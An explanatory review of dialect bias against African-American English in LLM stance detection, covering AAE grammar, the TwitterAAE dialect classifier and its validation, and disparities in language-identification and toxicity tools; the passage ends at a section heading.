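# Dialect bias in LLM stance detection: African-American English and Standard American English

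## Stance detection, African-American English and the meaning of dialect bias

Stance detection means deciding whether a writer is in favour of, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician, a policy, a company merger or a claim. Researchers apply it mostly to social media posts, increasingly using large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. African-American English (AAE) is a variety of English that many African Americans, and some other people, speak and write. Standard American English (SAE) is the variety that American schools teach and treat as the norm. An LLM shows dialect bias when it judges the stance of an AAE text and an SAE text differently even though both writers hold the same view.

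### Stance and sentiment

Stance is easy to confuse with sentiment, the emotional tone of a text. Aldayel and Magdy (2020), in *Stance Detection on Social Media*, a survey of the field, separate the two by what goes into them. Sentiment analysis in its basic form needs only a text T:

Sentiment(T) = {positive, negative, neutral}

"I am happy" has a positive sentiment without being about anything in particular. Stance needs a target G, which the researcher fixes in advance, and the formula also leaves room for information about the user U who wrote the text:

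Stance(T, U | G) = {favour, against, none}

One tweet can therefore express two stances at once, such as support for Clinton and opposition to Trump. An angry or unhappy author may well support the target. A tweet in the survey calls climate change "the biggest terror threat in the World", with hashtags for drought and floods. Its tone is negative, but its author favours the target, which is the proposition that climate change is the real concern. "I am sad that Hillary lost this presidential race" is also negative in tone but favourable to Hillary Clinton. A cheerful tweet can likewise express opposition. One about friends who are expecting babies ends with the hashtag #chooselife, and its author opposes legal abortion.

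A tweet's tone often doesn't match its stance. Aldayel and Magdy compared the two across 4,063 tweets from SemEval-2016, the first benchmark dataset for stance on social media, which covers Clinton, abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change. Only about 35% of the tweets in favour of their target had a positive tone. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.12 between tone and stance. A model that treats anger as opposition will misjudge many supporters, whatever dialect they write in. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* reports that LLMs are prone to this shortcut.

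The third label, "none", covers texts that touch on the subject without taking a side. *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tweet about the use of gender research in nursing, where the target is the feminist movement. Some experiments drop this label, which simplifies scoring but leaves a model with no suitable answer for an ambiguous tweet, since it must choose one of the other two.

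### Labelling from a prompt

Stance classifiers traditionally learned from large sets of texts that people had already labelled. An LLM can do the task zero-shot, that is, from instructions alone. (The term has a second meaning in this literature: some researchers call stance detection zero-shot when the target never came up in a model's training. The first meaning is the one that matters for dialect.)

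The usual prompt contains a short instruction, the permitted labels, the target and the tweet, as Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026) describe in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*. In one of their examples, the instruction describes the model as a stance-labelling assistant and the target is "Face masks". In the tweet, the writer is furious at people who refuse to wear a mask to save a life yet defend gun rights after a mass shooting. The prompt ends with "Stance (favor, against, none):" and the LLM completes it. Beck and colleagues also constrained the output to a fixed format, and they averaged their scores over three runs because an LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time.

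*Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) reports the one direct experiment on dialect and political tweets, which used a prompt of the same kind. The prompt defines stance classification as covering both expressed and implied opinions, then requires a one-word answer, FAVOR or AGAINST. It does not mention the tweet author's race or dialect, so anything the model infers about the author has to come from the tweet.

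People mostly use stance labels in aggregate. Aldayel and Magdy describe stance detection as a major tool in studies that measure public opinion on social media, particularly on political and social issues. *Analyzing political stances on Twitter* (2024) applied it to American political figures between May and November 2024, before the presidential election. For *PolitiSky24* (2025), Rostami, Rahimzadeh and colleagues collected the posts of more than 8,000 politically active users of Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They retrieved the posts that looked most supportive of Donald Trump or Kamala Harris and those that looked most hostile, then had an LLM use these to decide where each user stood on each candidate. The resulting dataset has 16,044 user-candidate labels, with an accuracy of 81%.

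An error rate of about one in five may be tolerable in a total if the errors fall evenly, but if they fall mainly on one group of writers and push in one direction, the total misstates what that group thinks. Well before LLMs took over such work, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) warned in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* that sentiment tools built on mainstream text might mischaracterise the opinions of dialect speakers or leave them out altogether. Similarly, a stance detection model can put an author on the wrong side or answer "none" when the author has plainly taken a side.

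### African-American English

African-American English has several other names, including African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), African American Language (AAL), Black English and Ebonics, which do not always refer to exactly the same range of speech. Linguists agree that it has its own grammar and is not SAE with mistakes. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, credit William Labov's 1972 work with establishing this, and add that the variety differs by region, generation and situation, as any other does.

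Habitual "be" is the best-known example of a rule that SAE lacks. "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school, not that he is on his way now. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, a guide by linguists at the University of Oregon, explains that SAE needs an adverb such as "always" to express the same meaning. The researcher Janice Jackson showed how firmly children know the rule by giving five- and six-year-olds a picture in which Elmo eats cookies while Cookie Monster, who normally eats them, has none. When asked who *is* eating cookies, the children pointed to Elmo. When asked who *be* eating cookies, most of the AAE speakers chose Cookie Monster, while most of the SAE speakers still chose Elmo.

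A second feature is the missing copula. AAE speakers can leave out a present-tense form of "to be" that SAE requires, as in "she fun". A third is negative concord, where two or more negative words express a single negation. For example, "can't nobody tell you" means that nobody can tell you. The negatives reinforce one another, so a reader who assumes they cancel out will misread the sentence. In AAE the pattern can stretch across clauses, as in ORAAL's example "I wasn't sure that nothing wasn't going to come up", where SAE would have "anything was".

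Writers also respell words. On Twitter, Blodgett and colleagues found "iont" for "I don't", "sumn" for "something" and "talmbout" for "talking about", which follow pronunciation. Other spellings, such as "dwn" and "dnt", only shorten the word and seem to belong to online writing.

Few of these features are enough on their own to identify a text as AAE. Negative concord and "ain't" occur in many vernacular varieties of American English, and no AAE speaker uses every feature all the time. ORAAL's linguists prefer to describe AAE as a continuum, so a tweet may contain many AAE features, very few, or only ones that a white speaker in the rural South could just as easily use.

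Dialect is distinct from race. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and not all AAE speakers are African American, as both Blodgett and colleagues and ORAAL's *What is African American Language?* state. Text in AAE gives a model a dialect cue whatever the author's race, while a Black author's tweets in SAE give it none. Experiments on AAE text therefore measure how a model treats a way of writing, which is connected to, but not the same as, how it treats Black authors as a group. Dubreuil and colleagues call AAE a linguistic marker, not a "deterministic racial classifier".

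Listeners associate African-American English (AAE) with Black speakers. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which listeners heard recordings without being told the speaker's race. They identified AAE speakers as Black more often than expected by chance, and attached racial stereotypes to them.

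### What counts as dialect bias

Dialect bias in stance detection is a difference in a model's judgement between AAE and SAE texts that express the same stance towards the same target. To find texts with the same stance, researchers can collect different tweets that human annotators labelled the same way, or write one message in both dialects. For example, Hofmann and colleagues, who studied judgements about speakers rather than stance, paired "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" with a version that begins "I am so happy". Writing one message in both dialects keeps the content constant if the rewriting preserves the meaning. Collected tweets are what people really posted, but AAE and SAE authors tend to post about different things.

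Kondapally, Smerdon and C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, call dialect bias covert when it arises "even in the absence of a dialect label". An ordinary stance prompt does not name the dialect, so any dialect effect under it would be covert.

Dialect bias is different from a model's political or topical bias. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2024), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, ask whether LLMs classify some politically charged stances more accurately than others. *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection* describes a preference for certain individuals and topics. Suppose a model's political leaning causes it to misclassify 20 of 100 pro-Trump tweets in AAE and 20 of 100 in SAE as against Trump. The model is treating the dialects alike. If it instead misclassifies 30 of the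 AAE tweets and 20 of the SAE tweets, the ten additional errors are a dialect disparity, which the political leaning can explain only if it affects the classification of AAE tweets more strongly.

A difference in labels that reflects a real difference of opinion is not bias either. If the AAE authors in a sample oppose Trump more often than the SAE authors do, an accurate model will return more "against" labels for them.

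The definition also leaves the cause of the bias open. The central hypothesis about the cause, which Dubreuil and colleagues state most directly, is that an LLM treats AAE as a social signal of who the author is, and that this influences the label. The model would associate a tweet's spelling and grammar with a kind of person whom its training data link to certain political views, making one label more probable than the words alone would justify. The effect should then be largest in short, ironic or ambiguous tweets, where the wording leaves the most room for interpretation.

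There is reason to take the idea seriously even before testing it, because explicit cues about a statement's source sway LLMs. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had LLMs judge whether political statements were positive, negative or neutral, and found that the models used the party name attached to a statement to judge it. But the comparison with dialect is limited, because a party name is explicit and highly relevant information, while a dropped "is" is neither.

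One could also object that information about the author is fair evidence. The formula in Aldayel and Magdy's survey allows the user as an input, and Beck and colleagues added biographies and earlier tweets to their prompts, with mixed results. They also point out that such clues can mislead, since someone whose biography declares support for vaccination may still tweet against one particular vaccine. The objection has some force when the aim is to guess a person's view from limited evidence, but much less when the tweet itself makes that view clear. In that case, relying on clues about the author leads the model to misread people who depart from the expected pattern. If a model associates AAE with opposition to Trump, for example, it will most often misread people who write in AAE and support him.

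## How a tweet is labelled as African-American English

To find such misreadings, researchers must know which tweets are in AAE, but stance datasets do not record this. Dubreuil and colleagues labelled their tweets with a classifier that Blodgett and colleagues released in 2016 along with TwitterAAE, a corpus of tweets. Many others have used the same resource, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists tests of sentiment analysis and language identification among its uses. The classifier learned from where people tweeted from and the words they used, rather than from tweets that linguists had labelled one by one.

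### From neighbourhoods to words

Blodgett and colleagues started with an archive of 16 billion public tweets from 2013. About 90 million of them had coordinates inside a US Census block group, which typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The researchers wanted casual conversation, so they dropped retweets, tweets with three or more hashtags, tweets from accounts with 1,000 or more followers, and anything containing "http", "follow" or "mention". That left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

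For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up what share of residents in the block group it was sent from were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets. Someone who tweets half the time from an area that is 90% Black and half the time from one that is 50% Black gets 0.70 for the non-Hispanic Black category. The four averages for user u form a list called π_u. They treat this list as a rough proxy for the author and the neighbourhood, not as the author's race.

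Their first attempt to get from neighbourhoods to dialect was a word list. They took the 100 words most typical of Black neighbourhoods and collected the users who wrote them often. This required arbitrary cut-offs, and it could not separate a person's AAE tweets from the same person's other tweets. They replaced it with a statistical model in which each of the four demographic categories has its own word distribution and each tweet can mix the categories:

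θ_m ~ Dirichlet(α π_u)

φ_k ~ Dirichlet(β/V)

z_t ~ θ_m, then w_t ~ φ_k for k = z_t

In the first line, θ_m is the mix of categories in tweet m. It is drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. The distribution is centred on the user's neighbourhood averages π_u, and the number α controls how closely each tweet's mix follows those averages. In the second line, φ_k is the word distribution of category k, which gives the probability of each of the V = 191,873 words in the vocabulary, and β keeps rare words from getting a probability of zero. In the third line, the model produces the word at each position t by drawing a category z_t from the tweet's mix and then a word w_t from that category's distribution.

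The data contain only the words and the neighbourhood averages, so Blodgett and colleagues had to infer the category behind each word. They used Gibbs sampling, which starts from provisional categories and goes through the corpus again and again, redrawing one word's category at a time. The probability of choosing category k is proportional to

(N_wk + β/V) / (N_k + β) × (N_mk + α π_uk) / (N_m + α)

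Every N is a count that leaves out the word in question. N_wk is the number of times word w is currently assigned to category k in the corpus, and N_k is the number of words in that category, so the first fraction measures how typical the word is of the category. N_mk is the number of words in this tweet assigned to category k, N_m is the number of words in the tweet, and π_uk is the user's neighbourhood average for category k. The second fraction therefore combines the categories of the tweet's other words with the neighbourhood average.

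Blodgett and colleagues set α to 10, which gives the neighbourhood the weight of ten extra words, about as many as an average tweet contains. Suppose that in a ten-word tweet, three of the other nine words currently belong to the African-American (AA) category. If the author's neighbourhoods are 80% Black, the second fraction is (3 + 8) / (9 + 10), or 0.58. If they are 10% Black, it is (3 + 1) / (9 + 10), or 0.21. A tweet from a mostly Black area can still fall largely outside the AA category if its words are typical of another category. The researchers ran 300 passes and averaged the counts from the last 50.

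With only two categories, AA and everything else, Spanish words ended up in the AA category. Using four categories moved them out of AA, but into the "Asian" category rather than the Hispanic one. Words from other foreign languages went there too, so in practice the "Asian" category partly collects non-English words. Across users, its correlation with the Census share of Asian residents was only 0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three categories.

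Blodgett and colleagues built their corpus from users for whom the AA category accounted for at least 80% of the words, and the Hispanic and "Asian" categories together for less than 5%. These users' 830,000 tweets form the AA-aligned corpus. An equivalent rule produced a white-aligned corpus of 7.3 million tweets. The word "aligned" is deliberately cautious, and *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), which labels users in a similar way, warns that people who are not Black may have written some of the "black-aligned" tweets.

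### What the validation covers

Blodgett and colleagues considered it impractical to check the tweets by hand, so they tested whether the AA category favours features that linguists had already described. For each of 31 respelled words that reflect AAE pronunciation, they divided the word's probability in the AA category by its probability in the other categories. Thirty of the words were at least as probable in the AA category as in the others. Thirteen were at least 100 times as probable, and "sholl", for "sure", was about 1,800 times as probable. The exception was "brotha", which seems to have passed into general use.

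They also searched both corpora for three grammatical constructions. Habitual "be", as in "I be tripping", was 11.9 times as frequent in the AA-aligned corpus as in the white-aligned one. Future "gone" or "gon", as in "she gon be single", was 14.3 times as frequent, and completive "done", as in "I done laughed so hard", was 8.7 times as frequent. The result for habitual "be" is the most persuasive because the model uses single words, not grammar, and "be" is common in both dialects. The model must therefore have identified these users from their other words. "Gon" is weaker evidence because the model could learn that spelling as a word.

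These results show that the AA-aligned corpus contains far more AAE than the white-aligned one. They do not give an error rate for labelling individual tweets, because a construction can be twelve times as frequent in one corpus and still be absent from most of its tweets. The 100% precision reported in the paper is for telling English from other languages. All three constructions became more common as a tweet's AA score rose to between 0.7 and 0.8, then less common above that, so a higher score does not always indicate more AAE. Blodgett and colleagues suggest that this decline may be because the highest-scoring tweets were shorter, averaging about seven words.

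### Scoring a new text

A tweet from a stance dataset usually arrives without a location, so the classifier has to score it from its words alone. It gives each word w_t a probability q_t(k) of belonging to category k, and repeats the calculation until the values settle:

q_t(k) ∝ (n_k + 1/16) × φ_k(w_t)

Here n_k is the sum of the other words' current probabilities for category k. The constant 1/16, which is the same for every category, replaces the neighbourhood information used in training. Its total weight over the four categories is a quarter of a word, compared with ten words for the neighbourhood information in training. The tweet's score for a category is the average of q_t(k) over its words.

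An AA score of 0.6 therefore means that the model attributes about 60% of the tweet's words to the AA category, not that the tweet has a 60% chance of being in AAE. Very short texts can get high scores on little evidence. If only one of a tweet's words is in the model's vocabulary, and that word is ten times as frequent in the AA category as in each of the other three, the tweet's AA score is 10/13, or 0.77. *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) points out that a tweet with no words in the vocabulary gets no usable score.

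Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested these scores directly in *Data Caricatures*. They ran the classifier on C4, a public collection of web pages used to train language models. Three AAE speakers who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics then read a sample of 1,054 pages that the classifier had labelled AAE and judged whether each contained recognisable AAE features.

| AA score | Pages in C4 | Share with AAE features |
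|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

Weighting each band by its number of pages gives an overall share of about 42%, and the share falls as the score rises. Many of the false hits were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. A method based on single words picks up any topic that people in Black neighbourhoods write about more often than others do, even if it has nothing to do with dialect. The classifier probably does better on tweets, because it was trained on them and they contain fewer keyword lists, but the test gives no reason to assume that a high score guarantees AAE.

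*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had three native speakers judge whether each of 2,000 tweets from TwitterAAE sounded like natural AAE. All three gave the same answer for 87.0% of the tweets. This figure measures how often the readers agreed, not how many tweets they accepted as AAE, so it doesn't show the corpus's accuracy. One tweet that the paper describes as recognisably AAE begins "That is why I wanna go back so badly" and contains little that is non-standard beyond "wanna", which is common in casual American speech of all kinds.

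### Political tweets

Dubreuil and colleagues applied the classifier to P-Stance, a dataset of tweets about Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Bernie Sanders, and gave each tweet the category with the highest score. This rule is much looser than the 80% rule used for the original corpus. With four categories, the highest score can be barely above 0.25. A tweet that scores 0.40 for AA, 0.35 for white, 0.15 for Hispanic and 0.10 for "Asian" counts as AAE, just like one that scores 0.95 for AA. The 80% rule also applied to everything a user had written, possibly hundreds of words, rather than to a single tweet. Even with the looser rule, only 339 tweets were labelled as AAE.

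The tweets themselves differ from those used in training. Campaign tweets often have several hashtags, and Blodgett and colleagues removed tweets with that many hashtags from the training data. The vocabulary dates from 2013, so it lacks later slang and slogans. Names may also distort the scores. If people in Black neighbourhoods mentioned Barack Obama more often than others did in 2013, his name would raise a tweet's AA score regardless of the author's dialect. Tweets that mention Obama probably also differ politically from tweets that don't, so the two groups in the experiment would then differ in content as well as dialect.

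Dubreuil and colleagues call the white category "Standard", although it reflects how people in white neighbourhoods tweet, which is often far from what schools teach. Blodgett and colleagues checked the words most typical of each category against a dictionary of more than 600,000 entries, and 58.2% of the white-aligned words and 79.1% of the AA-aligned words were missing from it.

Dubreuil and colleagues print an example of an AAE tweet that shows how little it can take to get the label. The tweet defends Biden and Obama, addresses Trump as "u", and includes the words "guess wat he got us out of that". It has no habitual "be" (the "be" in "would be respected" is standard), future "gone" or completive "done", and its verbs agree with their subjects. "Nope that's NOT true" has two negative words, but "nope" is a separate reply, so this is not negative concord. The "is" that AAE speakers can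 omit is present in "that's". The closing words, "with u only DOWN", lack a verb, but they also lack a subject, so they look more like a clipped phrase than an example of the missing copula, as in "she fun". The tweet's other nonstandard features are "wat", "u" and missing punctuation, which are habits of hurried typing in any dialect.

The person who wrote the AAE example may well speak AAE, since AAE speakers write plenty of sentences without any distinctive feature. But the tweet contains little that would help a model recognise the dialect. The SAE example opens with "Okay then, I'm on it!!!" and has its commas and apostrophes in place. The two examples differ mostly in how carefully they are typed.

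### What mislabelling does to a measured gap

If some of the tweets labelled AAE are not in AAE, the measured difference between the dialects changes. Suppose a model's recall for tweets against Trump is 0.80 in AAE and 0.70 in SAE. (Recall is the share of the texts with a given true label that the model labels correctly.) The true gap is 0.10. Now suppose that only 60% of the tweets labelled AAE are really in AAE, and that the model treats the other 40% like SAE. Recall for the labelled group is then

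0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.76

and the measured gap is 0.06. In general, if p is the share of tweets labelled AAE that really are AAE, the measured gap is p times the true one. With the 42% from the web pages, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as about 0.04. AAE tweets in the SAE group shrink the gap further. If they make up a share q of that group, the factor becomes p − q, although q should be small when AAE tweets are rare.

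A researcher who knows p can divide the measured gap by p to recover the true gap, but the uncertainty grows by the same factor. For example, a measured gap of 0.06 ± 0.05 becomes 0.10 ± 0.08, which is no more conclusive.

The calculation assumes that the model treats mislabelled tweets like any other SAE tweet, and the example tweet gives reason to doubt this. If mislabelled tweets tend to be hastily typed, a model may misread them for that reason alone. Let h be the gap between the mislabelled tweets and the SAE group. The measured gap is then

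p × (true gap) + (1 − p) × h

If p is 0.6 and h is 0.10, the experiment would show a gap of 0.04 even with no dialect effect. Mislabelling can therefore hide a real dialect bias or create the appearance of one, and the only way to find out which has happened is to check the labels.

### Detecting grammar instead of words

Newer tools search for the grammatical features of AAE directly. *A large-scale Twitter-based exploration of morphosyntactic geographic variation in African American English* (Masis, Eggleston and colleagues, 2022) compares how often 21 such features occur in tweets from different regions. Its co-authors include Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor, two of the three researchers behind the 2016 classifier.

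Some features are regular enough to detect with a simple rule. Porwal, Rozet and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM as a grammatical feature tagger for African American English*, wrote one for negative concord that looks for two negative words in the same clause. On 198 sentences from interviews with AAE speakers, it found every case and wrongly flagged one sentence, for an F1 score of 0.99. (F1 combines recall with precision, the share of a detector's hits that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) For habitual "be", which a word search cannot separate from ordinary "be", they trained a small neural network that reached an F1 of 0.92. Two small LLMs, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, did worse on both features. They tended to label non-standard English as AAE, and flagged "he ain't been back to finish yet" as negative concord although it has only one negative. The rule is less suited to social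 media because it uses punctuation and conjunctions to find the ends of clauses, and many tweets have no punctuation.

De Timmerman and colleagues ran a broader test on 100 five-turn passages from recorded interviews with AAE speakers. A linguist marked five features in the passages: habitual "be", the missing copula, negative concord, a missing "-s" as in "he come", and "was" or "is" with a plural subject. The researchers asked the LLMs one question per feature, repeated it five times, and took the majority answer. For comparison, they ran an older detector, a BERT language model that Tessa Masis's team had fine-tuned on interviews from the same collection. The scores below are macro averages, which weight the five features equally.

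| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, self-written prompt | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, hand-edited prompt | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, self-written prompt | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, self-written prompt | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Reasoning accounted for most of the improvement, mainly by reducing false positives. With the hand-edited prompt and no reasoning, fewer than a quarter of Gemini's detections of the missing "-s" were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small model from 2025, so current models may well do better. The test was limited, however, because each feature occurred in only 11 to 30 passages and the one linguist who marked them was not an AAE speaker. The passages were also transcribed speech, which lacks hashtags and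 the improvised spellings that make tweets hard to parse.

Unlike the 2016 classifier, a feature detector can quote the words that triggered its decision, as the LLMs in this test had to, so readers of a stance experiment can check each label. It would probably not have labelled the example tweet about Biden and Obama as AAE. But it misses AAE that has no distinctive grammar. Of the 100 five-turn passages, all from conversations with AAE speakers, 37 contained none of the five features, and tweets are usually shorter than these passages. It would also miss a tweet whose only AAE feature is a spelling such as "iont".

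Porwal and colleagues cite a worldwide survey in which negative concord occurs in 81% of varieties of English and habitual "be" in 27%, so habitual "be" is much better evidence of AAE. A sensible procedure would use the 2016 classifier to find candidate tweets, a grammar detector to sort them, and AAE speakers to make the final decision. If there were only a few hundred political tweets, the speakers could read them all.

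## Dialect disparities in toxicity, sentiment and language-identification tools

Most of the evidence that software treats AAE differently comes from tasks other than stance detection. Researchers have tested whether tools recognise AAE as English, how often they label it toxic, and what emotions they assign to it. Many of these tests used the 2016 classifier to find AAE tweets, usually with a cut-off of 0.8 or higher, so they share its labelling errors.

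### Language identification

Analysts who measure opinion on Twitter often first discard tweets that are not in English. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, tested whether language-identification tools also discard tweets in AAE. They ran four tools on 20,000 tweets from TwitterAAE, half AA-aligned and half white-aligned. After reading several hundred of the tweets, they judged that nearly all were in English, so a tool's accuracy is the share it labels as English. They also grouped the tweets by length, because short tweets are harder to identify. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest groups.

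| Tool | AA-aligned, up to 5 words | White-aligned, up to 5 words | AA-aligned, over 15 words | White-aligned, over 15 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| langid.py | 68.0% | 70.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| IBM Watson | 62.8% | 77.9% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 87.6% | 94.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Twitter's own tool | 54.0% | 73.7% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

The tools recognised AA-aligned tweets as English less often in 15 of the 16 comparisons. For three of the four tools, the gap was widest on the shortest tweets, which make up 41.7% of AA-aligned tweets in the corpus. The open-source tool langid.py also misidentified some longer tweets, classifying "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence.

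With Twitter's own tool, an analyst would keep 540 of every 1,000 short AA-aligned tweets and 737 of every 1,000 white-aligned ones. Blodgett and O'Connor calculate that opinions in the AA-aligned tweets would then appear 27% less frequent than they should, relative to those in the white-aligned tweets. If, for example, 80% of the AA-aligned tweets and 50% of the white-aligned tweets oppose a politician, and there are equal numbers of each, true opposition is 65%, but opposition among the kept tweets is about 63%. Even an error-free stance classifier would report about 63%, and a fairness test on those tweets would detect no bias.

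These tools are old, with Twitter's labels dating from 2013 and the others from May 2017. An LLM can also read a tweet without a separate language check. But filtering still affects which text LLMs learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from training data, and that AAE makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets.

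### Toxicity classifiers

Toxicity is an umbrella term for hateful, abusive and offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) illustrates dialect bias with scores from Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him", and AAE speakers don't find the sentence offensive.

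Sap and colleagues then trained neural networks on two widely used datasets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. One has 24,783 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The other has about 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none. On held-out tweets, the model trained on the smaller dataset wrongly labelled 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. The model trained on the larger dataset wrongly labelled 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned tweets.

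Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The model trained on the smaller dataset matched the crowd workers' labels on 94.3% of the AAE tweets, compared with 87.5% of the white-aligned ones. The workers had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive, so a model that overused this label was usually scored as correct. The true error rate may be higher than 46.3%, because the model was also scored as correct when it and the workers both called a harmless AAE tweet offensive.

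When Sap and colleagues applied the same model to TwitterAAE, it gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. They also tested it on tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, so this comparison did not rely on the 2016 classifier. The averages were 20.0% for African American participants and 13.5% for white participants. A smaller gap would be expected if many of the African American participants often tweeted in SAE. Neither collection has human toxicity labels, so calling these gaps errors requires assuming, as Sap and colleagues explicitly do, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other.

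*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* extended the test to five datasets, using simpler classifiers that count words and short phrases. The 11 negative categories included sexism, harassment and hate speech. The classifiers assigned nine of them to black-aligned tweets significantly more often than to white-aligned tweets, by factors of 1.1 to 2.7. For example, the classifier trained on the 24,783 tweets labeled 17.3% of black-aligned tweets and 6.5% of white-aligned tweets as offensive.

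Some of this gap comes from vocabulary. The form of the n-word ending in "-a", which many African Americans use casually, was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets. The researchers therefore compared only tweets that contained the word. The same classifier still labelled more of the black-aligned tweets offensive (41.8% against 34.7%), but it labelled fewer of them hate speech (57.8% against 64.5%). It gave one of the two labels to over 99% of the tweets in each group, so the word alone was enough to trigger a flag. Vocabulary does not explain every difference, however. Among tweets containing "bitch", a classifier trained on the larger dataset labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 2.7% of white-aligned ones, even though both groups shared the keyword.

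Later toxicity models have the same problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that toxic-bert, a widely used model, gave AAE text toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as SAE text.

### From annotators' labels to a model's errors

The bias can enter before anyone labels a tweet. Abusive tweets are rare, so researchers often search for them with lists of hateful or offensive words. Because AAE speakers use some of these words harmlessly, the search brings in many ordinary AAE tweets. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* gives this as the reason AAE is over-represented in the set of 24,783 tweets.

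Annotators then decide which tweets are toxic, often with little context. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) points out that annotators of the larger dataset saw no profile or surrounding conversation. Ratings also vary with annotators' own attitudes. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

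Together, the search and the labelling produce a correlation between AAE and toxicity labels in the training data. Sap and colleagues found that a tweet's AAE score had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one. They then removed the tweets containing each word in turn and recalculated. Almost all the correlations held, so no single word was responsible for them. The exception was the weaker correlation with "hateful" in the larger dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing the reclaimed n-word.

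A classifier turns such correlations into predictions. A word-counting classifier, for example, gives each word a weight and combines the weights of a tweet's words to set the odds of a label. Suppose "finna", which means "about to", occurs mostly in training tweets labelled offensive, so its weight multiplies the odds of "offensive" by four. A harmless tweet containing the word then has a 50% chance of the label (odds of 1 to 1) instead of 20% (1 to 4). A second such word raises the chance to 80%. Nothing in the training data shows that the word is harmless and that its association with the label came from the search terms or the annotators.

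The correlation does not show how much annotators are at fault, since AAE tweets found by searching for swear words may really be ruder than average. Sap and colleagues therefore tested the labelling itself by having three separate groups of crowd workers rate 1,351 tweets. The control group saw only the tweet, another group also saw the dialect inferred by software, and the remaining group saw the tweet with the author's likely race. Workers in the control group judged that an AAE tweet could be offensive to someone 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% for workers who saw the dialect and 30.1% for those who saw the likely race. Workers said the tweet offended them personally 26.9% of the time in the control group and 18.0% when they saw the likely race. The drop to 23.2% with dialect information was not statistically significant.

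However, the instructions identified the dialect and also told workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, so some workers may have just followed the hint. Others may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment still shows that the same words can get a different label depending on what annotators know and are told to consider.

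LLMs now do some of the labelling of hate-speech data. Telling human annotators a tweet's dialect can reduce bias against AAE, but telling LLMs appears to increase it. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used LLMs such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put AAE tweets in negative categories more often than SAE tweets and had a higher false positive rate on AAE tweets. Adding the dialect to the LLMs' prompts increased the rate at which AAE tweets received negative labels.

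### Swear words and grammar

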